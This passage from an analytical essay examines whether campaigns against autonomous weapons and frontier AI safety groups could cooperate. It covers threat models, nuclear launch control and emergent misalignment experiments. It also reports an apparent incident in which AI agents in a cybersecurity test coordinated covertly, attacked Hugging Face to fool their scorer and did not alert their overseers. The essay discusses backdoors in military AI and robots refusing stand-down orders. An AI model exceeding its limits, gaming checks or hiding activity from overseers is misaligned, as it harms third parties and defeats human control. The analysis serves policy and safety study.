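But killer robots were also speculative before 2012, when they had no victims, only a few academics were concerned about them, and the public was not demanding action. One organisation's backing was enough to bring in other organisations. The frontier campaign is in a somewhat similar position now, and a lack of victims would not necessarily keep it off the humanitarian agenda. Carpenter's research explains how an issue gets adopted, but she did not study whether adopting a second issue damages the first, so that fear is still conjecture.

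### The charge of science fiction

Opponents of a ban often bring up *The Terminator*, the film in which a military computer network called Skynet turns on humanity. In 2020 Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, accused activists of using Skynet imagery because it "presses the kind of emotive buttons" they needed. He added that nobody would defend killer robots of that sort, but denied that anyone was on a slippery slope to them.

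The coalition had anticipated this. Its 2013 launch statement quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey as saying that killer robots "are not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". Russell asked journalists to stop illustrating their articles with the Terminator and, by his own account, "failed miserably". Sharkey's remark matters for an alliance because a machine that pursues its own ends and escapes control is close to what the frontier groups fear most. Arms campaigners otherwise appear to have said little in public about existential risk, perhaps because they see it as someone else's subject rather than because they reject it.

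Solovyeva and Hynek think the damage goes beyond bad pictures. They use the term *grafting* for attaching a new cause to existing fears or laws. Supporters of a ban grafted their cause onto the fear of AI in general, at a time when Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were warning that AI might end the human race. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter described a "military AI arms race" and proposed a ban on autonomous weapons as the way to prevent it, although most military AI does not fire weapons.

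Governments defended AI in general. At the Geneva talks in 2018, the United States cited driverless cars, medical diagnosis and more accurate strikes as benefits of AI. China warned against any prejudged outcome that might "impede the development of AI technology". The coalition against autonomous weapons could answer that it did not want to impede civilian AI. A joint campaign would find that harder to say, because the frontier AI safety groups do want to impede some of it.

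These exchanges did happen, but they are weak evidence of what caused the deadlock. Solovyeva and Hynek chose representative texts and analysed their language, but they did not have a similar campaign without Terminator imagery for comparison. Armies that expect an advantage from a weapon would probably resist a treaty even if its supporters avoided such imagery. Solovyeva and Hynek also admit that many successful disarmament campaigns have included a wide range of voices.

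Carpenter's own work casts doubt on the idea that science fiction drives public opinion. On the Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, Carpenter reported a survey in which support for a ban campaign did not depend on whether the question mentioned "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". People found the machines frightening whatever they were called. Carpenter and Young later concluded that films may shape the ideas of devoted fans but have no measurable effect on everyone else.

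However, the label did affect media coverage, and surveys of the public can't show how diplomats react. Science fiction may matter more to policymakers than to voters, so for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. An official who wants to avoid a treaty needs only an excuse, and Ford's remark shows that Skynet can be used as one. The remark doesn't show that Skynet changed anybody's vote.

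Some groups close to the arms campaign would rather leave superintelligence out of the discussion for another reason. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions about people, accepts that powerful AI carries long-term risks. But in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that extreme positions on superintelligence get in the way of effective governance. In the subtitle, they urge readers not to focus on general AI and "Longtermist Abstractions", a reference to longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. The paper is not about weapons, but Stop Killer Robots will need the goodwill of groups that think this way as it does more on data and surveillance.

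### Why frontier campaigners might avoid weapons

Frontier campaigners who want an international agreement have to persuade the American and Chinese governments, including their national security officials. These officials may be quite receptive, because a general has no use for a system that nobody can control, and an official who worries about China may welcome strict rules on who gets access to the strongest models. They would probably be less willing to give up a weapon. A frontier group that supports a weapons treaty takes on a dispute with defence ministries that it could have avoided, and it may lose hawkish legislators, veterans and donors who liked its message about control.

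Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Aguirre had heard the objection by 2020, but only as a general worry. A reader of Transformer, a publication about AI policy, raised a similar concern about party politics in a comment. The reader feared that AI safety could come to look like another part of a left-wing "omnicause", and argued that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration. The comment was about activism in general and did not mention weapons. The Future of Life Institute has supported a weapons treaty for years and still raises plenty of money, but that is little evidence of how legislators would react.

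The other reason is that time and money are limited. A campaigner who expects superintelligence within three years has a strong case for working on nothing else. But the Future of Life Institute (2018) argued that research on immediate and longer-term AI safety drew its funding from "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", not from one fixed pie. It added that the two fields attracted different people. Someone who cared mainly about social justice would be more likely to study biased algorithms than superintelligence.

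That was a reasonable description of research in 2018, but it doesn't fit campaigning very well. A minister may have one hour for AI policy, and an organisation with one lobbyist in a capital has to decide what to ask for in that hour. Even at the institute, work on weapons and work on superintelligence must share one budget.

People on the other side think they are the ones losing out. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* argues that superintelligence gets more attention than autonomous weapons, even though the danger from the weapons rests on fewer assumptions about future technology. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the same grievance among AI ethicists, who think talk of extinction diverts money and talent from people whom algorithms already harm. Some of those who worry about extinction deny that they have the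 larger share. Survey experiments have tested whether warnings about extinction distract the public, but the argument that the causes compete for budgets and staff time rests mostly on common sense.

### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

The case for limited cooperation starts with the fact that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. He was thinking largely of judges, who may decide a case the same way while holding different theories of law. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached a similar agreement in the 1940s. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that they could agree on the list of rights as long as nobody asked them for their reasons.

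*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) brought the idea into AI policy. It proposed that researchers concerned with the harm AI does now and those concerned with what much more powerful AI might do later look for a policy both groups want and support it together. Each group would keep its own reasons, and they would not have to settle the argument about superintelligence first. The paper suggested military AI as one area for this cooperation.

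Limited cooperation between the arms and frontier campaigns could be fairly simple. Each would list the measures it already supports for its own reasons. If a measure appeared on both lists, the campaigns would write a joint text covering only that measure. Each side could then explain its support in a separate document with its own logo, with the arms groups citing dignity and the laws of war and the frontier groups citing the risk of catastrophe.

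This would avoid much of what the separatists fear. Human Rights Watch would not have to vouch for a forecast about superintelligence, and a frontier group would not have to endorse the whole weapons treaty. It might even make the measure harder to dismiss, because officials would have to answer both the legal argument and the argument about catastrophe. An official who thinks superintelligence is nonsense, or that machines will obey the laws of war, would have answered only one of them.

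Stix and Maas saw three weaknesses in an incompletely theorised agreement. It can be *brittle*, because the old disagreement may return as soon as circumstances change. It can be a *stopgap* that takes the pressure off before anyone has worked out a better rule. And it can be *vague*, if the parties choose words that each can interpret differently. All three are serious problems for a treaty that has to last for decades, but they matter less for a joint statement, which can be withdrawn or replaced.

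### Earlier attempts to bridge the divide

Stix and Maas were joining a debate that was already some years old. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, had pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some actions would reduce both short-term and long-term threats from AI, so nobody had to choose between them (Baum 2016). His *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested that they regroup. The important division, he thought, was between people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who develop it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could then together promote better norms, research and policy for all AI.

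Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) makes the more modest argument that the two sets of problems have many connections, and that people who work on one have good reason to take the other seriously.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the trouble because they mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they could be. Someone who cares about today's AI may still worry about effects that last for generations, and Prunkl and Whittlestone put most of their own work in that category.

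They gave an example of the resulting confusion. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had tried to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by using a survey of experts to argue that it was a long way off. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Etzioni and Bostrom's actual disagreement was about whether it was important and useful to work on the problem now.

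Prunkl and Whittlestone mention autonomous weapons as a typical near-term issue. Their four questions show why that label is too simple, and why AI in nuclear forces might interest both campaigns:

| Question | Autonomous weapons | Automated nuclear launch | Loss of control over frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the AI? | Available now | Available now | More capable than today's models in the worst scenarios |
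| When would the harm come? | Now, with possible lasting effects on war | In any nuclear crisis | Disputed |
| How certain is it? | Fairly well understood | Clear mechanism, unknown likelihood | Mechanism and likelihood both disputed |
| How extreme could it be? | From one death to mass killing | Billions of deaths | Human extinction |

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) applies a grid that companies often use to sort risks by likelihood and impact before deciding whether to tolerate each one, reduce it, pass it on or stop the activity that causes it. In the paper's illustration, runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while biased algorithms are extremely likely to do harm but on a smaller scale. A sensible organisation would deal with both, in proportion. Critics of the frontier groups could accept that extinction is possible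 and still argue that others give it too much weight.

Sætra and Danaher doubted that everyone would fill in such a grid, since some people regard the choice of risks as political from the start. They quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who said that people focused on existential risk were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms and had ignored years of earlier work. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and connected longtermism with eugenics. Even so, Sætra and Danaher saw a "perhaps slim" chance of a truce in a few areas, and one of their two examples was a ban on military uses of AI.

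Of these proposals, Stix and Maas's incompletely theorised agreement requires the least of the people involved. Baum wanted them to join new factions, and Sætra and Danaher wanted them to accept a common way of assessing risk. Stix and Maas's proposal requires neither, so campaigners who distrust one another are most likely to accept it.

The evidence for all five proposals is limited, though, because they rest on scholars' arguments rather than studies of coalitions that tried them. They also mostly concern researchers who work on bias and privacy rather than disarmament campaigners. No arms campaigner as prominent as Bender seems to have attacked the frontier groups in public, so cooperation may be easier here than the literature suggests. "Long-term" also no longer describes the frontier groups' worries well. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* noted in 2023 that uncontrolled AI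 might do serious harm within a decade, and many forecasts have shortened since.

### A demand both could support: human control of nuclear launch

A rule that only people may decide to launch a nuclear weapon is a good first test of cooperation, because each side could support it without relying on the other's argument. The arms campaign objects to machines deciding to kill, and a nuclear launch would kill on the largest possible scale. A fully automatic retaliation system would also come close to the campaign's definition of an autonomous weapon. The frontier groups could support the rule because nuclear war is a catastrophe in itself, and because an AI system that nobody can correct is far more dangerous if it can fire missiles.

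Biden and Xi accepted the principle in 2024 without a joint appeal from the two campaigns, so it is unclear whether one would add anything. It might help get the commitment into a binding text or extend it to other nuclear powers, but that is a guess.

Stix and Maas's three weaknesses all apply. A promise of human control over nuclear launch is vague if it leaves a president five minutes to approve software's recommendation. The agreement could be brittle if the frontier groups also wanted to keep AI out of early-warning systems while the arms groups preferred to concentrate on conventional weapons. The danger of a stopgap is greatest for the arms campaign, because a government could make an easy promise about nuclear launch, which it never intended to automate, and then cite it as proof that it takes military AI seriously while it buys autonomous drones.

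Another difficulty, which a frontier group might not expect, is that PAX and Article 36 also campaigned for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. People who want to abolish these weapons may read a rule about who should launch them as permission for a human to do it. To address this, the joint text could describe human control as a minimum for as long as the weapons exist, and each side could say elsewhere what it wants beyond that.

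### A demand that would divide them: a halt to frontier development

A halt to developing the most powerful AI is a much harder test. The nearest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but Bender, Gebru and many others in AI ethics criticized it angrily. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes how the dispute turned into a conflict between two identities.

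The same paper identifies the main disagreement as how likely AI is to escape human control. People who worry about this think it will eventually be possible, while their critics consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Most of the other disagreements follow from this one, including the one about which regulations are proportionate.

A simple inequality shows why that disagreement can be ignored for one demand and not for the other. Suppose that a measure would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by *p*, and that the catastrophe would do harm *L*. The measure also has other benefits, *B*, and a cost, *C*. It is worth supporting if

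B + pL > C.

For human control of nuclear launch, *C* is small. An arms campaigner who thinks that *p* is zero can still support the rule, because it has enough moral and legal value on its own. For a halt to frontier development, *C* is enormous, since it would include every medical or scientific advance that the halt delayed. *B* is small for the arms campaign, because a drone that hunts soldiers can run on modest software that a halt would not affect. An arms campaigner's case for supporting a halt therefore depends on *p* and *L*, and an incompletely theorised agreement is meant to avoid arguing about those. Some frontier campaigners reply that extinction makes *L* so large that even a tiny *p* is enough. Their critics see that as a reason to distrust this way of reasoning.

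The evidence from 2023 is indirect, because most of the letter's well-known critics were AI ethicists rather than arms campaigners. They also had other complaints, including suspicion of the AI companies whose leaders were warning about their own products. An arms group might be less hostile to a halt than Bender was. The coalition has also recently become interested in AI that advises officers on targets, which gives it more reason to care about what large general-purpose models can do. But caring about how armies use these models is very different from asking companies to stop building them.

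The two campaigns could still cooperate on nuclear launch if the frontier groups kept their call to halt development of the most advanced AI out of every joint text, though opponents could bring it up anyway. China's warning in 2018 about impeding AI development was easy to answer when the coalition wanted only a weapons treaty. It would be harder to answer if the coalition had a partner with a much larger budget that was publicly campaigning for the halt.

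## Whether the two dangers are connected

An alliance makes more sense if one danger can lead to the other than if they only sound alike. Researchers and campaigners have suggested four links. Opposing autonomous forces might react to each other in ways nobody intended. Armed forces might put general AI models into targeting and command. A small group might use automated forces to seize power without soldiers' consent. Training a model to kill might also make it behave badly in other work. The second link already exists, because the American military uses a general model in targeting, although nobody has shown that this has caused a loss of control. The other three are still hypotheses.

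### Two threat models

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and to whom. The arms campaign's threat model starts with a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, which may mistake a tractor for a tank. Campaigners also object to weapons that work perfectly, because a machine still kills someone on the basis of sensor data, and because a government that risks no soldiers may go to war more readily.

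In the frontier campaign's account, a company trains a general model, and training gives the model aims or habits that nobody chose. The model then acts on them so skilfully that people can't stop it, causing harm even if nobody intended any.

| | Autonomous weapons | Loss of control over frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A commander, ruler or armed group, through the weapon | The AI system, after a company has trained it |
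| What fails? | Sometimes target recognition, sometimes nothing technical | Training, and then the safeguards |
| Who suffers? | People within the weapon's reach, and many more if a war spreads | Possibly everyone |
| How fast? | Seconds for a strike, years for the effects on war | Disputed |
| Does better technology help? | It reduces mistakes but may make wars easier to start | Better alignment and monitoring help, but greater capability alone adds to the danger |

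The last row complicates an alliance. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its operators intend. Perfect alignment would remove most of what the frontier campaign fears, but it would also give a brutal government weapons that carry out its aims more reliably.

### What autonomous weapons do now

Many of the autonomous weapons now in use are loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area, find a target and crash into it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* cites a survey that found at least 24 models in 16 countries. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, homes in on radars. Newer models can recognise armoured vehicles, and some can pick out individual people. Russia's Lancet tracks its targets with a small commercial computer module made by Nvidia.

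In Ukraine, software often takes over part of the attack. Vasyl Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), a report for Radio Svoboda, quotes a user who says the AI can detect a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. The AI then marks the target with a little square and guides the drone to it.

Accounts differ on whether machines already choose whom to kill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* said in 2026 that fully autonomous AI weapons were "not currently in use". Two years earlier, Simmons-Edler and colleagues had written that weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere were already making lethal decisions without direct human involvement. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. A Harpy that finds a target radar on its own meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, so the newsletter's claim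 can only be true of some narrower category. The rest is hard to settle because armies and manufacturers are vague about which modes are used in combat.

The trend toward relying on machines is clearer. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that by February 2026 machines were holding more and more of Ukraine's front line. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train targeting models. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will end human targeting altogether.

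None of this requires a frontier model. The V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, carries a computer that performs 100 trillion operations a second. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared this with the threshold for American export controls on AI chips, which was then 4,800 trillion. The largest models run on clusters of such chips in data centres, and a drone that relied on a data centre would be useless once the enemy jammed its signal. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by someone at OpenAI, calls a general frontier model "an extremely poor fit" for directing a weapon.

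The best reason to think the dangers are separate is that a program that recognises tanks can't make plans, copy itself or deceive the people who test it. It can kill the wrong person, and a thousand copies can make the same mistake, but it poses no risk of loss of control in the frontier campaign's sense. Rules written for one kind of system would also largely not apply to the other.

### Easier wars and restricted research

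Simmons-Edler and colleagues, of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, think weapons that use narrow AI are dangerous enough without any link to superintelligence. They deliberately make their case harder to prove by assuming that the weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would.

A strong country that attacks a weak one with autonomous weapons would lose fewer soldiers and face less anger at home. The weaker country, unable to deter the attacker by killing its troops, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Two equally strong countries might be more willing to start small clashes, which could then grow. Fewer people on the battlefield would also mean fewer witnesses to war crimes. Better engineering would not solve these problems, because the temptation to fight grows as the weapons improve. The argument is plausible, but it rests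 on history and earlier studies rather than a direct test of whether such weapons make governments more willing to go to war.

The paper also warns that once armies depend on machine learning, governments may restrict who can study it and what they can publish. The United States has already refused visas to some Chinese researchers. The paper cites Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who then became the father of China's rocket programme. It argues that such restrictions are cruel, and also futile because the software and skills have already spread around the world.

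That is a problem for an alliance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns about losing control of it, was among the people whose calls for restrictions alarmed Simmons-Edler and colleagues. A researcher who joined the arms campaign to protect open science could therefore find that the campaign's new ally wanted to restrict some of it.

The 2024 paper's three main recommendations were that countries should not field autonomous forces that fight without people alongside them, should agree on levels of autonomy and which levels need regulation, and should disclose more about what their weapons can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes up all three again. The 2024 paper also urged researchers to resist the use of large general models in weapons, because such models would make it easier to build machines that could operate alone.

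The follow-up, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, looks more closely at how these systems fail. It proposes special oversight for military systems that use modern AI methods to help decide or advise on the use of lethal force, whether or not a human supervises. These criteria exclude the old Harpy but include software that recommends targets. The paper criticizes both campaigns, arguing that neither meaningful human control nor warnings about future general AI adequately address the faults of systems already in use. It recommends a voluntary international standards body over a fixed treaty, but would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from commanding human soldiers.

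Weapons and frontier models share some of those faults. Both may rely on neural networks whose reasoning people can't fully inspect, and both may fail in situations their training didn't cover. But a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert has no aims of its own. Tests for such failures might help both campaigns without showing that one danger causes the other.

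### When opposing machines meet

The follow-up gives a simple example of the escalation that Aguirre feared. An autonomous system patrolling a tense border mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. If a machine on the other side then does the same, people have briefly lost control, though neither machine is superintelligent or trying to escape.

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech by Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, describes how conventional systems could make nuclear war more likely. Autonomous weapons that loiter near another country's nuclear forces could make that country doubt its ability to retaliate and tempt it to strike first in a crisis. The Pentagon also plans to integrate its conventional and nuclear command systems. An enemy that hacked the conventional part might then seem to be attacking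 the nuclear arsenal.

There is no known case of two autonomous forces escalating a conflict in this way, and the war in Ukraine hasn't provided a test. The link is therefore a hypothesis, although Aguirre's corrected calculation shows that even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would matter.

If the hypothesis is right, it gives frontier groups a good reason to support arms control but gives arms groups much less reason to support limits on frontier models. Keeping rival machines apart, building in delays and requiring human approval would all reduce the risk, and none of these measures depends on how AI companies train their largest models.

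### General models in targeting and command

General models suit a military headquarters, where staff read reports, compare sources and draft plans, but they are a poor fit inside a small drone. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the Pentagon's Project Maven now includes Anthropic's Claude. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar, social media and other data, and lets officers choose a target, plan an attack and order it in one program. The newsletter cites an estimate that Maven allows 20 people to do targeting work that once took 2,000.

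That figure also shows how control could weaken while people remain formally in charge. If the amount of work is the same, each person is now responsible for a hundred times as many judgments. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment. A model's mistake, or an unintended aim from its training, could then affect how a weapon is used even though a person approved the decision.

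The early evidence on such models varies in quality. When the software company Palantir demonstrated a chatbot that recommended military actions in 2023, its performance reportedly worsened over time and a person had to intervene. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which language models tended to recommend escalation, including nuclear strikes, for reasons that were hard to follow. Those models are now badly out of date, and a simulation doesn't show what a real officer would do with the advice.

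Newer models are more capable, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on military AI (CNAS 2026). It says officers might distrust a system because an enemy may have tampered with it or because it may be misaligned. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, considers them too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons.

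### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The clearest recent case of general systems exceeding their limits did not involve weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into software and retrieve a code that proves they succeeded. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution.

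Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety group. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

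The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that a handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly attributes the incident to the company's own training. Attempts to get round the rules had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training had reinforced them. The agents also took on one another's goals. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

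The incident is strong evidence for part of the frontier campaign's threat model. General systems worked around technical controls, cooperated without permission and did harm that no human had ordered. The company's security alert came on 19 July, more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began. But OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what was happening, and the agents were pursuing a test score rather than power over people. The investigators spent only six days on site and OpenAI could redact their report, although they found no important unexplained omissions.

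*It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) treats AI-guided drones and scheming agents in a single argument. The July incident doesn't support that connection for most drones, whose software could not have done any part of it. The incident is more relevant to command systems. An army that used many general agents to plan operations would have to worry about agents cheating to meet a goal or passing bad instructions to one another. Nobody has reported this in a real military operation, so a loss of control through command software is still a hypothesis, but the July attack makes it much more credible.

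### Power without soldiers' consent

Rulers need people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed within days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this dependence restrains governments. Soldiers and police can refuse particular orders, and if a government harms their families and communities too much, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automation could weaken both restraints, while better surveillance would help the state break up protests before they grew.

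*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways to seize power. A dictator could build a force of drones and robots that always obeyed. Insiders could hide instructions in the software of an existing force, or staff at the company that made it could build in a backdoor. A foreign enemy could hack the force and take control of it, whereas an ordinary attack would only destroy it. The paper refers readers to research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on AI-enabled coups.

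Both campaigns have reasons to worry about this. The dictator's robots would do exactly what their owner wanted, which is the kind of harm arms campaigners fear from autonomous weapons in policing. Hidden instructions are closer to the frontier groups' concerns, because developers may not be able to find them in a large model. An automated army would also make a general system that escaped control more dangerous, since the system could seize weapons without persuading any soldiers.

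This too is a hypothesis, because no ruler has yet replaced an army or police force with machines. But the point about soldiers who refuse orders is well established and doesn't depend on any forecast of superintelligence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that people fight alongside the machines, which addresses this point fairly directly. Coalition members could support that recommendation on humanitarian grounds, though a ruler might still get by with a small, loyal crew.

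The two campaigns would find it harder to agree on giving the machines something like a conscience. A robot that judged its orders might refuse to fire on a crowd, as some soldiers have. But frontier AI safety groups want systems that people can correct and stop, and the same robot might also refuse a legitimate order to stand down.

### Whether learning to kill could spread

The fourth proposed link comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained in one harmful behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. As Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains, they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions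 unrelated to code, compared with none for the original model. Some of these answers suggested that AI should enslave humans.

Later work confirmed the effect but made it look less general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues had picked the questions behind the 20 per cent figure because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, and both were very large. In one test, a model had to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust. It wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code.

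The bad behaviour usually appeared late in training, so Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping early and still keep an average of 93 per cent of the skill they were trying to teach. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects, so insecure code isn't the only cause.

*Emergent misalignment and the Anthropic dispute* (2026) applies this research to the military. It argues that using frontier models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons creates a significant risk of emergent misalignment, and it reports a small test. The experimenters trained copies of a model on three sets of 3,000 conversations and then counted misaligned answers to general questions:

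| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None added | 0.25% |
| Mild disregard for privacy | 0.25% |
| Strong disregard for privacy | 11.25% |
| Rash autonomous action | 0.00% |

This gives some support to the surveillance half of the argument but none to the weapons half, because the test used no data about weapons. Its model was also far smaller than the two that misbehaved consistently in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, so the zero may not hold for a frontier model. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the same small model misbehaved after the strong privacy training.

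The effect also depends on whether the model is retrained. Using an existing model to choose targets doesn't change it, and a drone's target recogniser has no general views to corrupt. The risk arises if a company or an army retrains a general model for military work. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a realistic case, in which a defence ministry retrains a model that refuses too many requests and accidentally makes it deceive its users.

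How the training presents the killing might matter. In the original experiments, the model gave users flawed code without warning them. When the examples stated an educational reason for the flaws, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, though *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that telling the model about a cybersecurity class brought a little of it back. Training that openly presents attacks as lawful orders may be closer to the educational examples than to the undisclosed flaws. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless material passed standard tests, then misbehaved when a prompt mentioned coding. A military model might similarly pass a general safety test and misbehave only in military work.

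The claim that learning to kill would spread to a model's other behavior is the least supported of the four links and the easiest to test. Researchers could train one copy of a large general model on realistic targeting decisions and another on similar decisions that involve no killing, then compare how the two behave on everything else. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

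## What each campaign means by human control

Both campaigns want "meaningful human control", but they mean different things by it. Arms campaigners started using the phrase in 2013 for decisions to attack, and frontier groups now use it for AI systems in general.

### How the phrase began

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but doubted that it ruled out much. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire without the supervisor's approval would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the software applied the laws of war correctly.

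Article 36 argued in April 2013 that a person always sets some of the parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. Control in that weak sense rules out nothing, so the group called for "meaningful" control and set three conditions for it. First, the people responsible for an attack need information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects, the aims of the mission and why the system has proposed a particular object as a target. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

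The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no formula determines what counts as excessive. The campaign group Article 36 argued that such rules have force because people choose to follow them and could choose otherwise. This was its main objection to leaving the judgment to computers, and it would still apply if better software made fewer mistakes.

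The full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". One attack might hit several objects, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon went on to further attacks that each needed separate consideration. Many people soon shortened the phrase to "meaningful human control". In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the short version could refer to control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks, and urged people to specify which they meant. For example, a general who can launch and recall a weapon controls the system, but may not have considered any of the attacks it makes.

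Without its ending, the phrase was easier to use for other purposes. By April 2016 it had become part of the definition of the weapon. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memo to delegates by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard law clinic IHRC, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) later noted an emerging consensus that the talks should focus on the form of human control rather than on defining the weapon.

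### What the standard requires in practice

Campaigners want limits on how an army uses a weapon, an operator who understands it, and a chance to intervene. Governments came fairly close to writing this down in 2026, in paragraph 36 of a draft report. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the delegates, lists its main parts:

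- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical;
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets or mission;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The limits help because an operator who can't see every target in advance can still know roughly what the weapon will meet. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre of countryside at random, at a rate of λ an hour. If a drone searches A square kilometres for T hours, the expected number of arrivals is

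λAT.

If one vehicle arrives per square kilometre every five hours, λ is 0.2. A half-hour search of 4 square kilometres would then see 0.4 arrivals on average, with about a one-in-three chance of at least one. A 12-hour search of 100 square kilometres would see an average of 240. A commander can plan for one stray car before launch but cannot think through 240 unknown vehicles.

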